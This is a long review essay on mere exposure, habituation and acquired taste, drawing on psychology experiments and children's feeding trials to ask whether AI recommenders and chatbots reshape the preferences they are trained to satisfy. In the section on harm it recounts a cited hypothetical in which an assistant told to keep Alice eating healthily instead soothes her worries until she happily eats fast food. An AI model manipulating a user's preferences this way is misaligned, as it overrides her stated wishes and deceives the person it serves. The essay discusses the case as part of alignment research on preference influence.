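# Mere Exposure and Acquired Taste as Evidence That AI Systems Reshape the Preferences They Satisfy

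## The claim, and the terms needed to test it

The mere exposure effect, which psychologists have studied under that name since the 1960s, is a rise in liking for something that comes from repeated contact with it, without reward or argument. An acquired taste is a liking, learned through experience, for something a person first found neutral or unpleasant, such as coffee or blue cheese. Both matter for artificial intelligence (AI) because AI systems now choose or produce much of the music, pictures, text and conversation that people meet, and developers train many of these systems to satisfy people's preferences. If repeated contact changes those preferences, a system can change the preferences its developers trained it to satisfy.

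A music service might add electronic tracks to the daily mix of a listener who did not choose the style and has no strong feelings about it. Some weeks later, the listener might search for the style by name, and the service would log the search as a preference and supply more.

Porcaro, Gómez and Castillo (2022), in *Assessing the Impact of Music Recommendation Diversity on Listeners*, deliberately set up something close to this. They recruited 110 people in Italy, Spain and Portugal who did not often listen to electronic music, and sent them a three-minute mix every weekday for four weeks. Half the participants got mixes from twenty different genres and half got only trance. At intervals the participants said how often they would be open to an hour of electronic music, on a scale from 0 (not even once a month) to 5 (every day). Openness rose slightly over the four weeks, but the rise was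 no longer statistically significant a month after the mixes stopped, so it may not have lasted. The screening had kept out fans of the genre, but not people well disposed to it. The median answer was 4 from the beginning, which left little room for growth on the scale.

### The argument in steps

The general claim, that AI systems reshape the preferences they satisfy, needs more than one such case. It runs as follows:

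1. Repeated exposure to a thing changes how much people like it.
2. AI systems now control much of what people are exposed to.
3. The changes in liking spread to similar things, and they last.
4. Therefore the preferences that developers train AI systems to satisfy are partly the product of those same systems.

Step 1 is the oldest part of the claim and the easiest to test, since an experimenter can play a tune or serve a food a set number of times and ask for ratings. Madison and Schiölde (2017), in *Repeated Listening Increases the Liking for Music Regardless of Its Complexity*, played people 40 pieces of music 28 times each over about four weeks, and liking kept rising. Most of the evidence for this step comes from laboratory experiments and feeding trials. Newer experiments test whether repetition has the same effect with AI-made pictures, music and writing, and with chatbots. Step 1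 uses the word "changes" rather than "rises" to describe liking because repetition can also bore people.

Step 2 concerns deployment, so its evidence must come from systems in everyday use. Recommender systems, software that chooses which items each user sees, order the videos in a YouTube feed, the products in an Amazon search and the posts in an Instagram timeline, as *Agentic AI* (2026) describes. Chatbots influence exposure through their recommendations, and *Auditing Preferences for Brands and Cultures in LLMs* (2026) found that AI assistants have stable leanings of their own when they recommend brands and institutions. Gemini and GPT leaned strongly towards the United States, while the Chinese assistant DeepSeek leaned less strongly towards any country. Such leanings matter because a system that only mirrored its user would mostly repeat what the user already liked. "Much" is the least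 precise word in the argument, and step 2 may hold for a teenager who finds nearly every song through a feed but fail for someone who plays the same shelf of records.

Step 3 claims that the change in liking extends beyond the items a service showed and that it lasts, and either claim can fail without the other. If liking rises only for the exact songs a service played, the service has changed a listener's view of some songs but hardly touched the listener's taste. If the change fades in a month, it may not deserve to be called a change of preference. Experiments that test unfamiliar items, or that test people again after a break, bear on this step, and mathematical models bear on how fast the changes could build up. Unlike a trial, a deployed service has no scheduled last session, so a liking that lasts only as long as the exposure can still persist for years in someone who never leaves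 the service.

The conclusion also requires a step missing from the first three: somebody has to collect data on people's preferences after exposure has changed them. *The Lock-in Hypothesis* (2025) describes this feedback loop for language models, which learn from incoming data on human preferences while their output influences those preferences. It adds that such influence need not be harmful or irreversible. Kanwal and Tran (2026) conclude more broadly in *Constructive Alignment* that a system that helps form preferences also helps generate the signals it optimises. The strength of the loop depends on how a given system gets its data.

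### How AI systems use preferences

A recommender system on a large platform typically retrieves a set of candidate items from the whole catalogue, then ranks them for the particular user. Early consumer systems aimed mainly at relevance to what the user had searched for or used before. According to *Agentic AI*, platforms have since converged on inferring preferences mainly from behaviour, such as how long a user lingers on an item and whether the user finishes it, shares it or comments on it. Behaviour yields far more data than ratings do, and it reflects what people do rather than what they report. Some recommenders use reinforcement learning, in which software learns by trial which actions bring the highest total reward. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024) explains that the reward in these systems is usually engagement,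 such as clicks, added up over time. Each click reflects the user's tastes at that moment, including any changes that earlier recommendations have made to them.

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains an AI system towards outputs that people rated higher, and developers use it for the language models behind chatbots. People compare or score a model's answers. Developers then fit a second model, the reward model, to those judgments so that it predicts how highly people would rate an unrated answer. Finally, a training algorithm adjusts the language model towards answers with high predicted scores. During that last stage, the reward model's predictions replace human ratings, and the reward model stays fixed unless developers collect new ratings and fit it again.

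The feedback loop is more direct for recommenders than for RLHF, because the person whose feed contained electronic music on Monday supplies the clicks that shape Tuesday's feed. In RLHF, the raters need not be users. Altered tastes reach the next model only if the developer gathers ratings from users, or if the raters have themselves read enough AI-written text for it to affect their judgment.

Carroll and colleagues argue that in both cases the usual techniques represent human preferences by a single, unchanging reward function. Alignment here means making AI systems act according to people's preferences, and fixed-target alignment means any method that records those preferences at some moment and optimises for them as if they did not change. Carroll and colleagues also offer a mathematical model, the dynamic reward Markov decision process (DR-MDP), in which the person's reward function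 can change.

### What would count as a changed preference

A preference here means a disposition to rank or choose some things over others. Researchers can't observe it directly, so they infer it from ratings, choices or behaviour. A preference shift is a lasting change in that disposition, rather than a passing mood or measurement noise. There is no agreed threshold for how long a change must last, but a reasonable minimum is that it survives a break from whatever caused it. By that standard, Porcaro and colleagues found a change in openness but did not establish a preference shift. They did not rule one out either, because their analysis included only 94 people, most of whom scored near the top of the scale.

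Exposure is contact with a thing. Zajonc (1968), in *Attitudinal Effects of Mere Exposure*, reserved the phrase "mere exposure" for a condition that "just makes the given stimulus accessible to the individual's perception". He defined it narrowly because earlier studies of contact between people had mixed exposure with cooperation, reward and other factors, so nobody could tell what exposure alone contributed. The same problem arises with AI. A song that starts playing by itself comes fairly close to mere exposure. But when a chatbot agrees with its user, remembers the user's problems and offers reasons, the mere exposure effect is only one of several possible explanations for any change in the user's tastes.

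Generalisation is the spread of a change in liking from the items a person met to others of the same kind. Gordon and Holyoak (1983), in *Implicit Learning and Generalization of the "Mere Exposure" Effect*, showed it with strings of letters. In one version of their experiment, 36 students looked at 16 strings that all obeyed a hidden rule about which letters could follow which. They then rated 24 new strings, half of which obeyed the rule, for liking on a scale of 1 to 7. Before hearing that there was a rule, they gave the rule-following strings 4.29 on average and the others 3.89. A separate group of 22 people who had seen no strings beforehand gave averages of 3.54 and 3.67, which did not differ significantly. The exposed students had come to like a pattern, including new examples of it. Musical style is also a pattern of sorts, so the result is suggestive for step 3, though a preference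 among letter strings requires no sacrifice and competes with nothing else in a person's life.

Repetition can also weaken a response through habituation, which Gershman (2024), in *Habituation as optimal filtering*, defines as the reduction of responding to repetitive stimuli. It occurs even in plants and single-celled organisms. The response usually recovers at least partly after a rest, and the decline is partly specific to the stimulus, so a different one brings the response back up. Someone who is sick of a song in June and enjoys it again in September has habituated and recovered, and their underlying preference may never have changed. But Gershman also lists effects of repetition that last for days or weeks, so a test the next morning cannot distinguish boredom from a change of taste.

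### When ratings, choices and behaviour disagree

Liking is the pleasure an experience gives, and wanting is the drive to seek it again. The two normally rise and fall together, as *Predicting Behavior With Implicit Measures* notes, but they can diverge, most clearly in addiction. Robinson and Berridge (2024), in *The Incentive-Sensitization Theory of Addiction 30 Years On*, recount a study in which cocaine users could press either of two buttons. On one day, one button delivered salt water and the other a dose of cocaine too small to feel. The users said that both were worthless and gave only salt water, yet they pressed the cocaine button more. A count of presses or clicks is therefore primarily evidence of wanting, and liking can only be inferred from it, whether or not a playlist acts like cocaine.

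Milder disagreements are common. People state different preferences depending on whether a researcher asks them to choose between options, rate them or put a price on them. Kanwal and Tran conclude from such findings that asking people about their preferences itself influences how those preferences form.

The measures in the electronic music study also disagree with one another. The group that heard twenty genres rated its sessions somewhat lower than the trance group did, though the difference was statistically weak. But it was clearly more willing to explore the full tracks afterwards: in the median session, 15 of its members opened the playlist, against nine in the trance group. A recommender that learned from clicks would therefore have favoured the varied mixes, while one that learned from ratings would have leaned towards trance. Scores on a reaction-time test, which measured how readily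 participants associated the names of electronic genres with pleasant or unpleasant words, drifted from slightly positive to neutral while stated openness rose. In the final survey, participants recalled having been roughly neutral about listening to the genre before the study and described themselves as more open now, but most had put themselves near the top of the openness scale at the outset. The survey used different questions, so the comparison is rough, but it is a reason to distrust anyone's memory of how an algorithm has changed their taste.

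### Change, cause and harm

Discussions of AI and taste often conflate the questions of whether people's tastes change, whether an AI system caused the change, and whether the change is bad. Evidence about one question may not help answer the others.

Testing whether tastes change requires measuring the same people's tastes more than once. A log of their choices is not enough. Li, Jiang and Liu (2026) point out in *What Social Media Teaches Us About Accumulative AI Risks* that repeated selection of the same kind of content may reflect a preference the user already had, the influence of earlier exposure, or both. They extend this point to chatbots, where a user's next prompt may partly reflect the assistant's previous replies.

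Showing causation requires a comparison with what would have happened otherwise. Porcaro and colleagues had no group that went without electronic music, so the rise in openness could partly come from answering the same questionnaire every week, or from wanting to please the researchers. In *Tailored to you*, Akbulut, Breuch and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned 992 people to chatbots with or without personal information about them, for five daily conversations about relationships. Feelings of closeness to the chatbot, and views of its competence and usefulness, depended more on sustained exposure than on personalisation. Random assignment gives a good estimate of the effect of personalisation. But because every group talked to a chatbot, the design is weaker at separating the chatbot's effect from that of spending five days thinking and answering questions about one's relationships.

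Measuring a change in someone does not show that it is harmful; that also requires a standard of harm. Advice is often meant to change people, and Li and colleagues mention studies in which AI companions reduced loneliness, at least for the moment. They say an assessor must name the bad outcome and then examine how it relates to the use of AI. Even that may not be enough when the outcome is a person's own preferences. Carroll and colleagues imagine Alice, who asks her AI assistant to help her eat healthily and to refuse any later request for unhealthy food. The assistant is trained to maximize her future satisfaction, so it soothes her worries about her health instead, and she ends up happily eating fast food. She approves of the result, though her earlier self might have been horrified by it. If the assistant had coaxed a reluctant Alice into loving vegetables, many people would judge its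 influence quite differently, although the change in her preferences would have the same structure.

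## Laboratory experiments on repeated exposure: when liking rises and when it falls

Psychologists had been testing the effects of repeated exposure on their students for decades before Robert Zajonc named the mere exposure effect. Zajonc recounts a 1924 study in which Moore and Gilliland played jazz and classical records once a week for 25 weeks. Liking for the classical records rose, while liking for the jazz did not change. In the 1930s Abraham Maslow projected 15 paintings on four consecutive days, and six days after the last showing his students liked them better than 15 others by the same artists. The students also sat in the same chairs throughout, and none wanted to move when he asked near the end.

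These results mostly agree, but Zajonc did not find them compelling. The experimenter was usually the students' teacher and often told them beforehand which pieces he preferred. Students often answered aloud, so they could copy one another. Few experimenters varied which items they repeated, so a repeated piece could have scored well simply because it was good.

### Zajonc's experiments

In the first of his own experiments, Zajonc had 72 people come in one at a time, supposedly to learn to pronounce foreign words. The experimenter showed a card with a seven-letter nonsense word, such as "nansoma", for about two seconds, said it aloud and had the participant repeat it. Each word came up 1, 2, 5, 10 or 25 times, in random order. The experimenter then said the words were Turkish adjectives and asked the participant to guess how good or bad their meanings were, on a scale from 0 to 6, for these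 words and two new ones. Zajonc rotated the words between participants so that every word served at every number of repetitions, so a pleasant-sounding word could not bias the result. All 12 words got better average ratings from people who had seen them at least five times than from people who had seen them twice or less.

Practice makes a word easier to say, and that alone might make it seem nicer. So in the second experiment Zajonc used invented Chinese-like characters, which participants could not pronounce and only looked at. In the third he used yearbook photographs of male students and asked participants how much they might like each man. Repetition raised the ratings of 11 of the 12 characters and 9 of the 12 faces.

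Average ratings rose by about one point on the seven-point scale. Between no exposure and 25 exposures, they went from 2.56 to 3.61 for nonsense words, from 2.67 to 3.78 for characters, and from 2.79 to 3.61 for photographs of faces. The midpoint was 3, so ratings moved from slightly unfavourable to slightly favourable. Zajonc asked about liking only for the photographs. For the words and characters, he asked people to guess how good the meaning was, and assumed that those who guessed a better meaning also had a better attitude towards the symbol.

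Ratings rose roughly in a straight line when Zajonc plotted them against the logarithm of the number of exposures. On such a curve, every doubling of exposures adds the same amount to the rating, so going from one exposure to two raises it as much as going from 10 to 20. Zajonc used this to explain why Amster and Glasman had found no effect with ordinary English words. An adult may have already encountered a common word a thousand times, so ten more exposures increase the total by only 1 percent. If the same relationship holds for music, a dozen plays could noticeably change someone's liking for an unfamiliar genre but would barely change their liking for one they have heard since childhood.

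Zajonc also collected correlations from everyday life. High-school students in the American Midwest, for instance, gave higher ratings to flowers whose names appear more often in print, with the rose at the top. He conceded that people may grow many roses because they already like them, or may like roses because so many grow around them. The main evidence that exposure affects liking therefore comes from the experiments.

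### How large and how reliable the effect is

In 1989 the psychologist Robert Bornstein published a meta-analysis that pooled the results of 208 experiments from the two decades after Zajonc's monograph. The average correlation between exposure and liking was r = 0.26, where 0 means no relation and 1 a perfect one. Exposure is therefore associated with about 7 percent of the variation in ratings (the square of the correlation). The rest comes from other factors, such as the item itself and the person's mood.

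Suppose half of a large set of ratings are for things people had seen repeatedly and half are for things new to them, with the ratings in each half following a bell curve. A correlation of 0.26 then means that a randomly drawn rating for a repeated item would be higher than one for a new item about 65 times in 100, compared with 50 if repetition had no effect. The effect on a single judgment is modest, but it could still change what a large population listens to if a service pushed everyone towards the same style rather than pushing different people in different directions.

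Bornstein found that liking typically peaked after about 10 to 20 exposures. Montoya, Horton and colleagues (2017), in *A re-examination of the mere exposure effect*, studied the shape of the relation more closely, using 268 curves from 81 articles. They found a positive slope combined with a negative quadratic term. In symbols, liking after *n* exposures is roughly

*L*(*n*) = *a* + *bn* − *cn*²,

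where *a* is the initial liking and *b* and *c* are positive. Such a curve rises until *n* = *b*/2*c* and then falls, like an upside-down U. With the invented values *b* = 0.12 and *c* = 0.004, liking would peak after 15 exposures, 0.9 points above where it began, and would be back at its starting level after 30.

The difference between this curve and Zajonc's affects predictions about what a recommender system does to its users. On Zajonc's logarithmic curve, more repetition always increases liking a little, whereas an inverted U implies that a system could eventually reduce the liking it had created. A negative quadratic term doesn't cleanly distinguish the two, because a curve that only levels off can also produce one.

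Montoya and colleagues found the inverted U for every kind of visual stimulus they examined, but not for sounds. That fits Madison and Schiölde's finding that participants' liking for music was still rising after 28 hearings. Users might therefore tire of an image feed sooner than of a music service. But Montoya and colleagues also concluded that no existing model of the effect adequately explains their results, so it is risky to extend the pattern to untested products.

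Averages from published studies may also be too high. *Mental Rehearsal Increases Liking for Repeatedly Exposed Stimuli* (Kirby, 2014) lists five reports of failures to find an expected effect and suggests that researchers may have left many more unpublished. *Study challenges idea that we prefer faces we've seen more often* (Young, 2022) describes the most thorough failure since then, a set of four experiments by Jason Chow and colleagues at Vanderbilt University, each with 50 younger and 50 older adults. Participants saw 24 neutral faces varying numbers of times and, a few minutes later, rated 48 faces for how much they thought they would like the person. Repetition made no difference in any of the experiments. Participants did show a preference for younger faces, so carelessness is unlikely to explain the result. Chow's team suggests that people may hesitate to say they like or dislike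 someone from a face alone, in which case the result would not apply to songs or pictures. Zajonc's results were also least consistent for faces.

The newest experiments are small, and their results conflict. In 2024, *Prior brief meditation reduces distractor inhibition during cognitive interference* reported that people who had just meditated preferred neutral faces they had already seen (4.60 against 4.28 in one group, 4.64 against 4.26 in another). The control group showed no effect (4.27 against 4.30). Its state of mind was presumably closer to that of most people looking at a screen. Krishnan (2025), in *The Influence of Familiarity on Preference and Trait Judgments*, found that students rated images they had seen often more highly, but tested only 41 of them.

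Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Aesthetic Processing Differences Between Representational and Defamiliarized Photographic Images*, showed 40 people the same 40 photographs of buildings twice. Half were ordinary photographs, and half were hard-to-read images that layered nine exposures. The second viewing did not change how often people judged a photograph beautiful, though it did change their brains' electrical responses to the ordinary ones. One extra viewing is very few by the standards of this research, so the result doesn't contradict liking peaking at 10 or 20 viewings. It suggests that a single repetition in a feed is unlikely to matter much.

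### Why repetition might raise liking

Psychologists have proposed several mechanisms, and these predict different things about which exposures count.

Zajonc himself suggested that repeated exposure increases liking by reducing wariness. An animal needs to be careful around something new, but its caution wears off if nothing bad happens. He cites the biologist Konrad Lorenz's description of a young raven that flees from an unfamiliar object and stares at it from a high perch for hours before approaching. He also opens his monograph with a news report about a student who attended a class at Oregon State University inside a big black bag. The student's classmates were hostile at first, then curious, and finally friendly.

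To test the idea, Zajonc measured how much nonsense words changed people's skin conductance, a sign of arousal. The reaction shrank with repetition and levelled off after seven or eight exposures. A word shown only once, on the 67th trial, still produced a strong reaction, so participants had got used to particular words and not just to being in a laboratory.

If repetition increases liking only by reducing wariness of the unfamiliar, it should have little effect on things people already feel comfortable with, and it should never make liking fall. Wariness may also lead people to explore things they don't like. Zajonc's colleague Albert Harrison measured how much one group of people explored various stimuli and how much another group liked them. The correlation was −0.69 for nonsense words and for characters, and −0.60 for faces. People tended to look most at the stimuli that were liked least,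 perhaps because they were still checking whether those stimuli were safe. A burst of clicks on an unfamiliar kind of video could also reflect wariness rather than liking.

A second family of explanations relies on fluency, the ease with which the mind processes something. Repetition makes a thing easier to process, and people either enjoy that ease directly or mistake it for liking. The mistake should be rarer when people know why the thing feels familiar. Bornstein and D'Agostino (1992) tested this in *Stimulus Recognition and the Mere Exposure Effect* by comparing stimuli shown for 5 milliseconds, too briefly to see consciously, with stimuli shown for longer. The 5-millisecond flashes produced the larger effect. However, *Salience Theory of Mere Exposure* (Mrkva and Van Boven, 2020) reports that more recent work suggests the effect may be smaller, or absent, when people are unaware of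 the exposure.

*Towards Psychologically-Grounded Dynamic Preference Models* (Curmei, Haupt and colleagues, 2022) describes a product-design experiment in which people repeatedly saw pictures of invented but plausible products, such as a smoke filter, in different proportions. Each exposure to a given proportion raised its attractiveness by about 0.2 points on a seven-point scale. When the presentation drew attention to how unfamiliar the product was, the gain dropped to 0.03. People may discount a feeling of ease once they notice where it might come from, although a reminder that something is strange could also keep them wary. A playlist that places a new style between familiar tracks resembles the ordinary condition, while a banner that announces "something different for you" resembles the one that drew attention to unfamiliarity.

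The figure of 0.2 points per exposure is useful because few others give a rate, but that rate can't hold for long. It would add five points over 25 exposures, whereas Zajonc's participants gained about one point from 25 exposures on a scale of the same length. The figure probably describes the first few encounters with something new.

Daniel Berlyne's two-factor account, from 1970, explains why liking can decline, which wariness and fluency do not. While people are still learning what a thing is like, each encounter reduces their uncertainty, which is pleasant. Boredom also builds with each encounter and keeps growing as learning slows, so liking follows an inverted U that peaks where the two effects balance. *Mere Exposure Effect Is Sometimes Insensitive to Mood Inductions* treats the reduction of uncertainty as a prominent explanation in its own right.

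Berlyne's account implies that liking for complex things peaks later than liking for simple ones, because complex things take longer to learn. The evidence is mixed. Six of the nine relevant studies in Bornstein's review found stronger effects for complex stimuli, but Madison and Schiölde found that liking for music rose regardless of its complexity. The account also suggests that a break from exposure helps liking recover, because boredom can fade while the learning remains.

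In a typical experiment, some items appear often and others rarely, so the frequent items stand out. Mrkva and Van Boven argue that people may like these items because they stand out, and that the absolute number of exposures, which researchers have been counting, may matter little. As preliminary evidence, they compared older experiments in which people had seen certain Chinese characters nine times. On a scale from −3 to 3, those characters scored 0.77 on average when other characters in the same slideshow appeared three times, 0.20 when others appeared 81 times, and −0.02 when others appeared 243 times. This comparison is only suggestive because the numbers come from different experiments with different participants.

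Mrkva and Van Boven then varied absolute and relative exposure separately in their own experiment. People who saw an item nine times liked it more when the other items appeared less often than when they appeared more often. The absolute number of exposures had no significant effect. Frequent items also provoked stronger feelings and more extreme judgments. That could explain why repetition increases liking more for neutral and pleasant things than for unpleasant ones, since judging a pleasant thing more extremely also means liking it more, whereas more extreme judgments of an unpleasant thing would counteract the increase in liking.

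If liking depends on relative exposure, a system that showed its users more of everything would leave their preferences roughly unchanged, while one that gave a single style a larger share would raise liking for that style, even with a modest number of exposures. Multiplying a gain per exposure by the number of exposures would then be the wrong way to estimate a system's influence.

Kirby's experiments give a different reason to doubt that exposure alone explains the rise in liking. In the first, 85 students kept four letters in mind and pressed the space bar whenever one of them appeared. Four other letters appeared just as often but required no response. On a reaction-time test of positive and negative associations, students favoured the letters they had been rehearsing. Pressing the key might have caused this, so Kirby repeated the experiment with 367 students, some of whom had to press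 the key for the unrehearsed letters instead. Students again favoured the rehearsed letters. When they simply picked the more attractive of two letters, the advantage was smaller, about a third of a standard deviation. With abstract pictures in place of letters, it rose to nine tenths of a standard deviation.

Both sets of items appeared equally often, so exposure alone cannot explain the difference. The theory that people mistake ease for liking doesn't easily explain it either, since students had the most reason to remember the rehearsed items. The difference suggests that what a person does with an item matters more than whether it appears on the screen. Someone who hums a recommended song on the way to work, or types out a request for more pictures in a certain style, is rehearsing it, unlike someone who leaves a playlist running in another room.

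More than one of these explanations may be true. Only Berlyne's was designed to explain a decline in liking, and none yet explains both the inverted U for pictures and its absence for sounds.

### Impressionists and Thomas Kinkade

Unlike nonsense words, works of art differ in merit, so popular works may be popular because they are good rather than because people see them often. The psychologist James Cutting examined this in 2003 with 66 pairs of French Impressionist paintings, each pair by the same painter and on a similar subject. He and an assistant searched Cornell University's libraries for reproductions of the paintings and found 4,232 in 980 books. When students chose between the two paintings in a pair, they preferred the more often reproduced one in nearly 60 percent of cases, even though the students in his first study recognised fewer than 3 percent of the pictures.

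Cutting offered two pieces of evidence against the idea that publishers simply reproduce the better painting. Children aged 6 to 9, who had seen little Impressionist art, chose the more reproduced picture only 51 percent of the time. This evidence is weaker than it looks, because the children mostly seemed to like bright colours, and an eye for quality may take years to develop. In his final experiment, a more direct test, he showed slides of the paintings during 21 lectures in a psychology course, for about two seconds each and without comment. The less reproduced picture in each pair appeared four times and its partner once. At the end of the course, 116 students chose the more reproduced picture 48 percent of the time, compared with 57 percent in a class that judged the same pairs without having seen the slides.

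A few brief exposures over a term apparently cancelled the advantage gained from years of exposure in books and posters. Students saw the slides 12 to 84 days before the test, whereas Chow's participants waited only a few minutes. The main weakness is that Cutting did not randomly assign students to the comparison group, whose members had taken the course two years earlier.

All of Cutting's paintings came from major artists, so his results don't show whether people would come to like anything they saw often enough. Meskin, Moore and colleagues (2013) tried the same procedure with what they considered bad art, landscapes by the American painter Thomas Kinkade, whose work many critics despise. They also used little-known landscapes of similar colour and subject by the Victorian painter John Everett Millais. *University of Tennessee lecturer investigates response to 'bad' art* (2013) reports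 that 57 students saw the paintings at varying frequencies during seven weeks of classes, then rated all 60 images on a 10-point scale. The more often they had seen a Kinkade, the less they liked it.

The result for Millais is less clear. The Tennessee account reports no significant change, but an earlier announcement from the University of Leeds, *Does increased exposure to a piece of art make us like it more?* (2013), quotes one of the researchers as saying that students liked his paintings more after exposure. The more cautious Tennessee account is probably safer to rely on. If it is right, Meskin and colleagues found a drop in liking for Kinkade but did not reproduce the gain Cutting found for good art.

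Their explanation is that repeated viewing lets people see what is wrong with a picture. Meskin compares the Kinkades to a badly made ale, whose faults may not show in the first sip but are obvious after a few drinks. If that is right, exposure mainly helps people find out what deserves to be liked, rather than creating the liking itself.

But the result has other possible explanations. One painter represented all bad art and another all good art, so any difference between their work could be responsible. Kinkade's colours are strong, and people may tire of strong stimuli sooner. *How we learn to like*, a review of research on food, describes the same pattern with flavours. People tend to prefer stronger flavours at first, but that preference weakens with repetition. Liking can also fall when artistic quality isn't involved. In *The effects of exposure to attractive and unattractive infant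 faces*, participants saw the same photographs 25 times, and their liking for the unattractive faces fell. Mrkva and Van Boven's account would predict that exposure raises liking less, or possibly lowers it, for anything people disliked to begin with.

Meskin and colleagues also report that they considered using paintings by an artist named Eloyan as further examples of bad art, but dropped the paintings from the experiment after coming to like them. They reasoned that if the paintings were really bad, they should have liked them less with time. This choice makes their conclusion harder to test, because selecting bad art partly by whether it gets worse on repeated viewing assumes some of what the experiment was meant to show.

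Both studies are compatible with a limited role for repetition. It can lead people to prefer one picture over another of similar merit, but it may fail, or backfire, with pictures they find ugly or tiresome. This rules out the strongest claim about AI systems, that they could teach people to like whatever they supplied. It leaves open the weaker claim that they can shift people's preferences among options of similar quality. A music service that picks from thousands of competent songs is closer to the conditions of Cutting's study than to those of Meskin's.

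### How enjoyment wears off

Other researchers start with things people already enjoy and measure how the enjoyment fades, an effect psychologists call hedonic adaptation. Curmei and colleagues collected several such results for the kinds of material that recommender systems supply, all measured on 100-point scales of happiness or enjoyment.

| What people experienced | Exposure | Average fall in points |
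|---|---|---|
| A song | From 10 seconds into the song to one minute | 15 |
| A painting | Three viewings of 15 seconds | About 12 |
| Pictures from an image search | Six viewings of 10 seconds | 1.75 to 7.75, depending on sentimental value |
| A sticker they had chosen for an everyday object | Three days | 4.5 |

These falls are large compared with the gains in exposure experiments. Zajonc's gain of one point on a scale from 0 to 6, or about 17 points out of 100, took 25 exposures, whereas the song lost 15 points in less than a minute. But most of the song's loss must reverse, as habituation usually does after a rest, because otherwise listeners would detest every song by the end of an album. The loss therefore can't be a preference shift.

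Repetition seems to raise liking in one set of experiments and lower it in another. Liu and colleagues suggest that this is partly because researchers ask for ratings at different times. In a typical exposure experiment, people look first and rate afterwards, while in studies of aesthetic fatigue they rate the same things repeatedly, and the ratings reflect their declining interest. Boredom during a session could therefore hide a rise in liking that shows only later. How much people like something at the start probably matters too. Students had picked their stickers because they liked them, so their liking had more room to fall than to rise, while a nonsense word starts close to neutral. Initial liking cannot be the whole explanation, though, because people also came to like the unattractive infant faces less.

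Switching to new items only partly relieves boredom. *Is There a General "Art Fatigue" Effect?* (Mikuni, Specker and colleagues, 2022) reports three laboratory studies in which people looked at one artwork after another. Viewing times and beauty ratings both fell as the session went on, among both Eastern and Western participants. Because people might have been rushing to finish, the researchers designed the second study so that looking for less time would not end the session sooner, and ratings still fell. Viewing times and ratings also declined in the third study, which examined the influence of breaks within the session. Since the decline applied to art in general rather than to a particular picture, a feed of images could tire its users even if it never repeated one.

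Repeated items seem to gain more liking when they are mixed with others. In Bornstein's meta-analysis, as Mrkva and Van Boven report, exposure had a moderate effect when many items appeared in the same presentation, and no significant effect when people saw one item repeatedly on its own. Boredom could explain this, because other items give people a rest from each one. Salience could also explain it, because an item that appears alone has nothing to stand out from. Cutting also mixed his slides, and never showed the same painting on two successive class days. Recommender systems often do something similar for commercial reasons, returning to a song or a style at intervals among other items. If the laboratory results carry over, this builds liking better than playing the song on repeat.

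### From a laboratory rating to a lasting taste

Most of these experiments measured liking within minutes of the last exposure. The few with longer delays offer some support for a lasting effect. According to Cutting's summary of the literature, effects are weak after short delays and relatively strong after delays of up to two weeks. The effect on his own students' choices was still present after gaps of up to 84 days, too long for a passing mood to explain it. But he tested them only once, so we don't know whether they still leaned towards the same paintings a year later, after further exposure to art on posters and calendars.

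Neutral stimuli suit these experiments because people have no prior opinion of them, but for the same reason they show little about how exposure affects an opinion someone already holds. Zajonc describes an experiment in which women first saw nonsense syllables with different frequencies and then chose between boxes of nylon stockings labelled with those syllables. They tended to take the box with the more frequent label. A real choice is a better measure than a rating, but nothing else distinguished the boxes. A listener with a favourite genre has years of exposure to it, and so a reason to resist a new one. On Zajonc's logarithmic curve, a few weeks of exposure to the new genre would quickly raise liking for it but hardly change liking for the old favourite, which suggests that the listener would add a taste more than replace one.

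Laboratory participants also see whatever the experimenter shows them, while people using a feed can skip a video after two seconds or close the app. They may therefore never see something they dislike at first the 10 or 20 times it would take for them to like it. The effect might then be strongest for things people don't dislike enough to avoid, such as background music.

When liking spreads to new items, it may not reflect a developing taste. Kirby cites a 2000 study by Monahan, Murphy and Zajonc in which repeated exposure increased liking for similar items that people had never seen, and even for some dissimilar ones. A developing taste could explain the result for similar items, like the rule-following letter strings in Gordon and Holyoak's experiment, but not the result for dissimilar ones. If repetition makes people a little more favourable to whatever comes next, a higher rating for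 an unheard trance track is evidence of a taste for trance only if the same listeners rate something unrelated no higher than before.

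## Feeding trials and acquired tastes

Feeding trials provide the best evidence on whether a changed taste lasts. People can easily give a generous rating in a laboratory, but in a feeding trial they have to eat the food, and researchers can weigh what is left. Exposure often continues for weeks or months, and many researchers test the same people again long after it ends.

Most of these trials involve young children and vegetables, because health researchers want children to eat more vegetables. Children are still forming their tastes and eat largely what adults give them, so the results may overstate how much adults' tastes can change. The trials on salt and sugar mostly involve adults, which makes them a useful check.

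### Daikon in Danish kindergartens

Karagiannaki, Ritz and colleagues (2021), in *Optimising Repeated Exposure*, tested daikon, a white radish, on kindergarten children near Copenhagen. They chose it because they expected the children not to know it and to have no strong feelings about it. Three groups received seven afternoon snacks of grated daikon, either twice a week, once a week or once every two weeks. A control group received none. But all four groups tasted daikon in test sessions before and after the series, and again three and six months later. The analysis covered 159 children aged 3 to 6. When the researchers offered them up to 200 g of sliced daikon, the children ate the following average amounts, in grams.

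| Group | Before | After the series | 3 months later | 6 months later |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Twice a week | 30 | 61 | 54 | 110 |
| Once a week | 9 | 64 | 40 | 82 |
| Every two weeks | 15 | 75 | 82 | 90 |
| Test sessions only | 13 | 35 | 54 | 85 |

Just after the series, the groups that had received the snacks ate 31 to 60 g more than at the start, and the control group ate 22 g more. Six months later, all four groups were eating 70 to 80 g more than at the start. Liking changed in a similar way. On a scale of three smiley faces, the control group's rating rose from 2.0 to 2.7, while the other groups ended between 2.5 and 2.8.

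Karagiannaki and colleagues conclude that a few small tastings may be enough. They may be right, but growing children eat more anyway, and these children may also have become more comfortable with the test sessions. The trial can't separate these explanations because no group tasted daikon for the first time at the end. It shows that the children's acceptance of daikon rose and stayed higher for six months, but not that the seven snacks caused the increase to last.

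The trial also shows that a short series can mislead. Children who got daikon twice a week ate 57 g at the sixth snack and only 42 g at the seventh, which looks like boredom. But six months later they ate more than any other group. A recommender system that dropped a style of music at the first dip in listening could be treating temporary habituation as a loss of interest.

### How many tastes it takes, and for whom

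*Developing Healthy Food Preferences in Preschool Children Through Taste Exposure, Sensory Learning* (Nekitsing, Hetherington and Blundell-Birtill, 2018) reports that children generally need 8 to 10 exposures to accept a new vegetable. Some studies found an increase after five exposures, and in the daikon trial intake levelled off around the fourth to sixth snack. Parents often stop too early because they mistake a child's grimace for lasting dislike.

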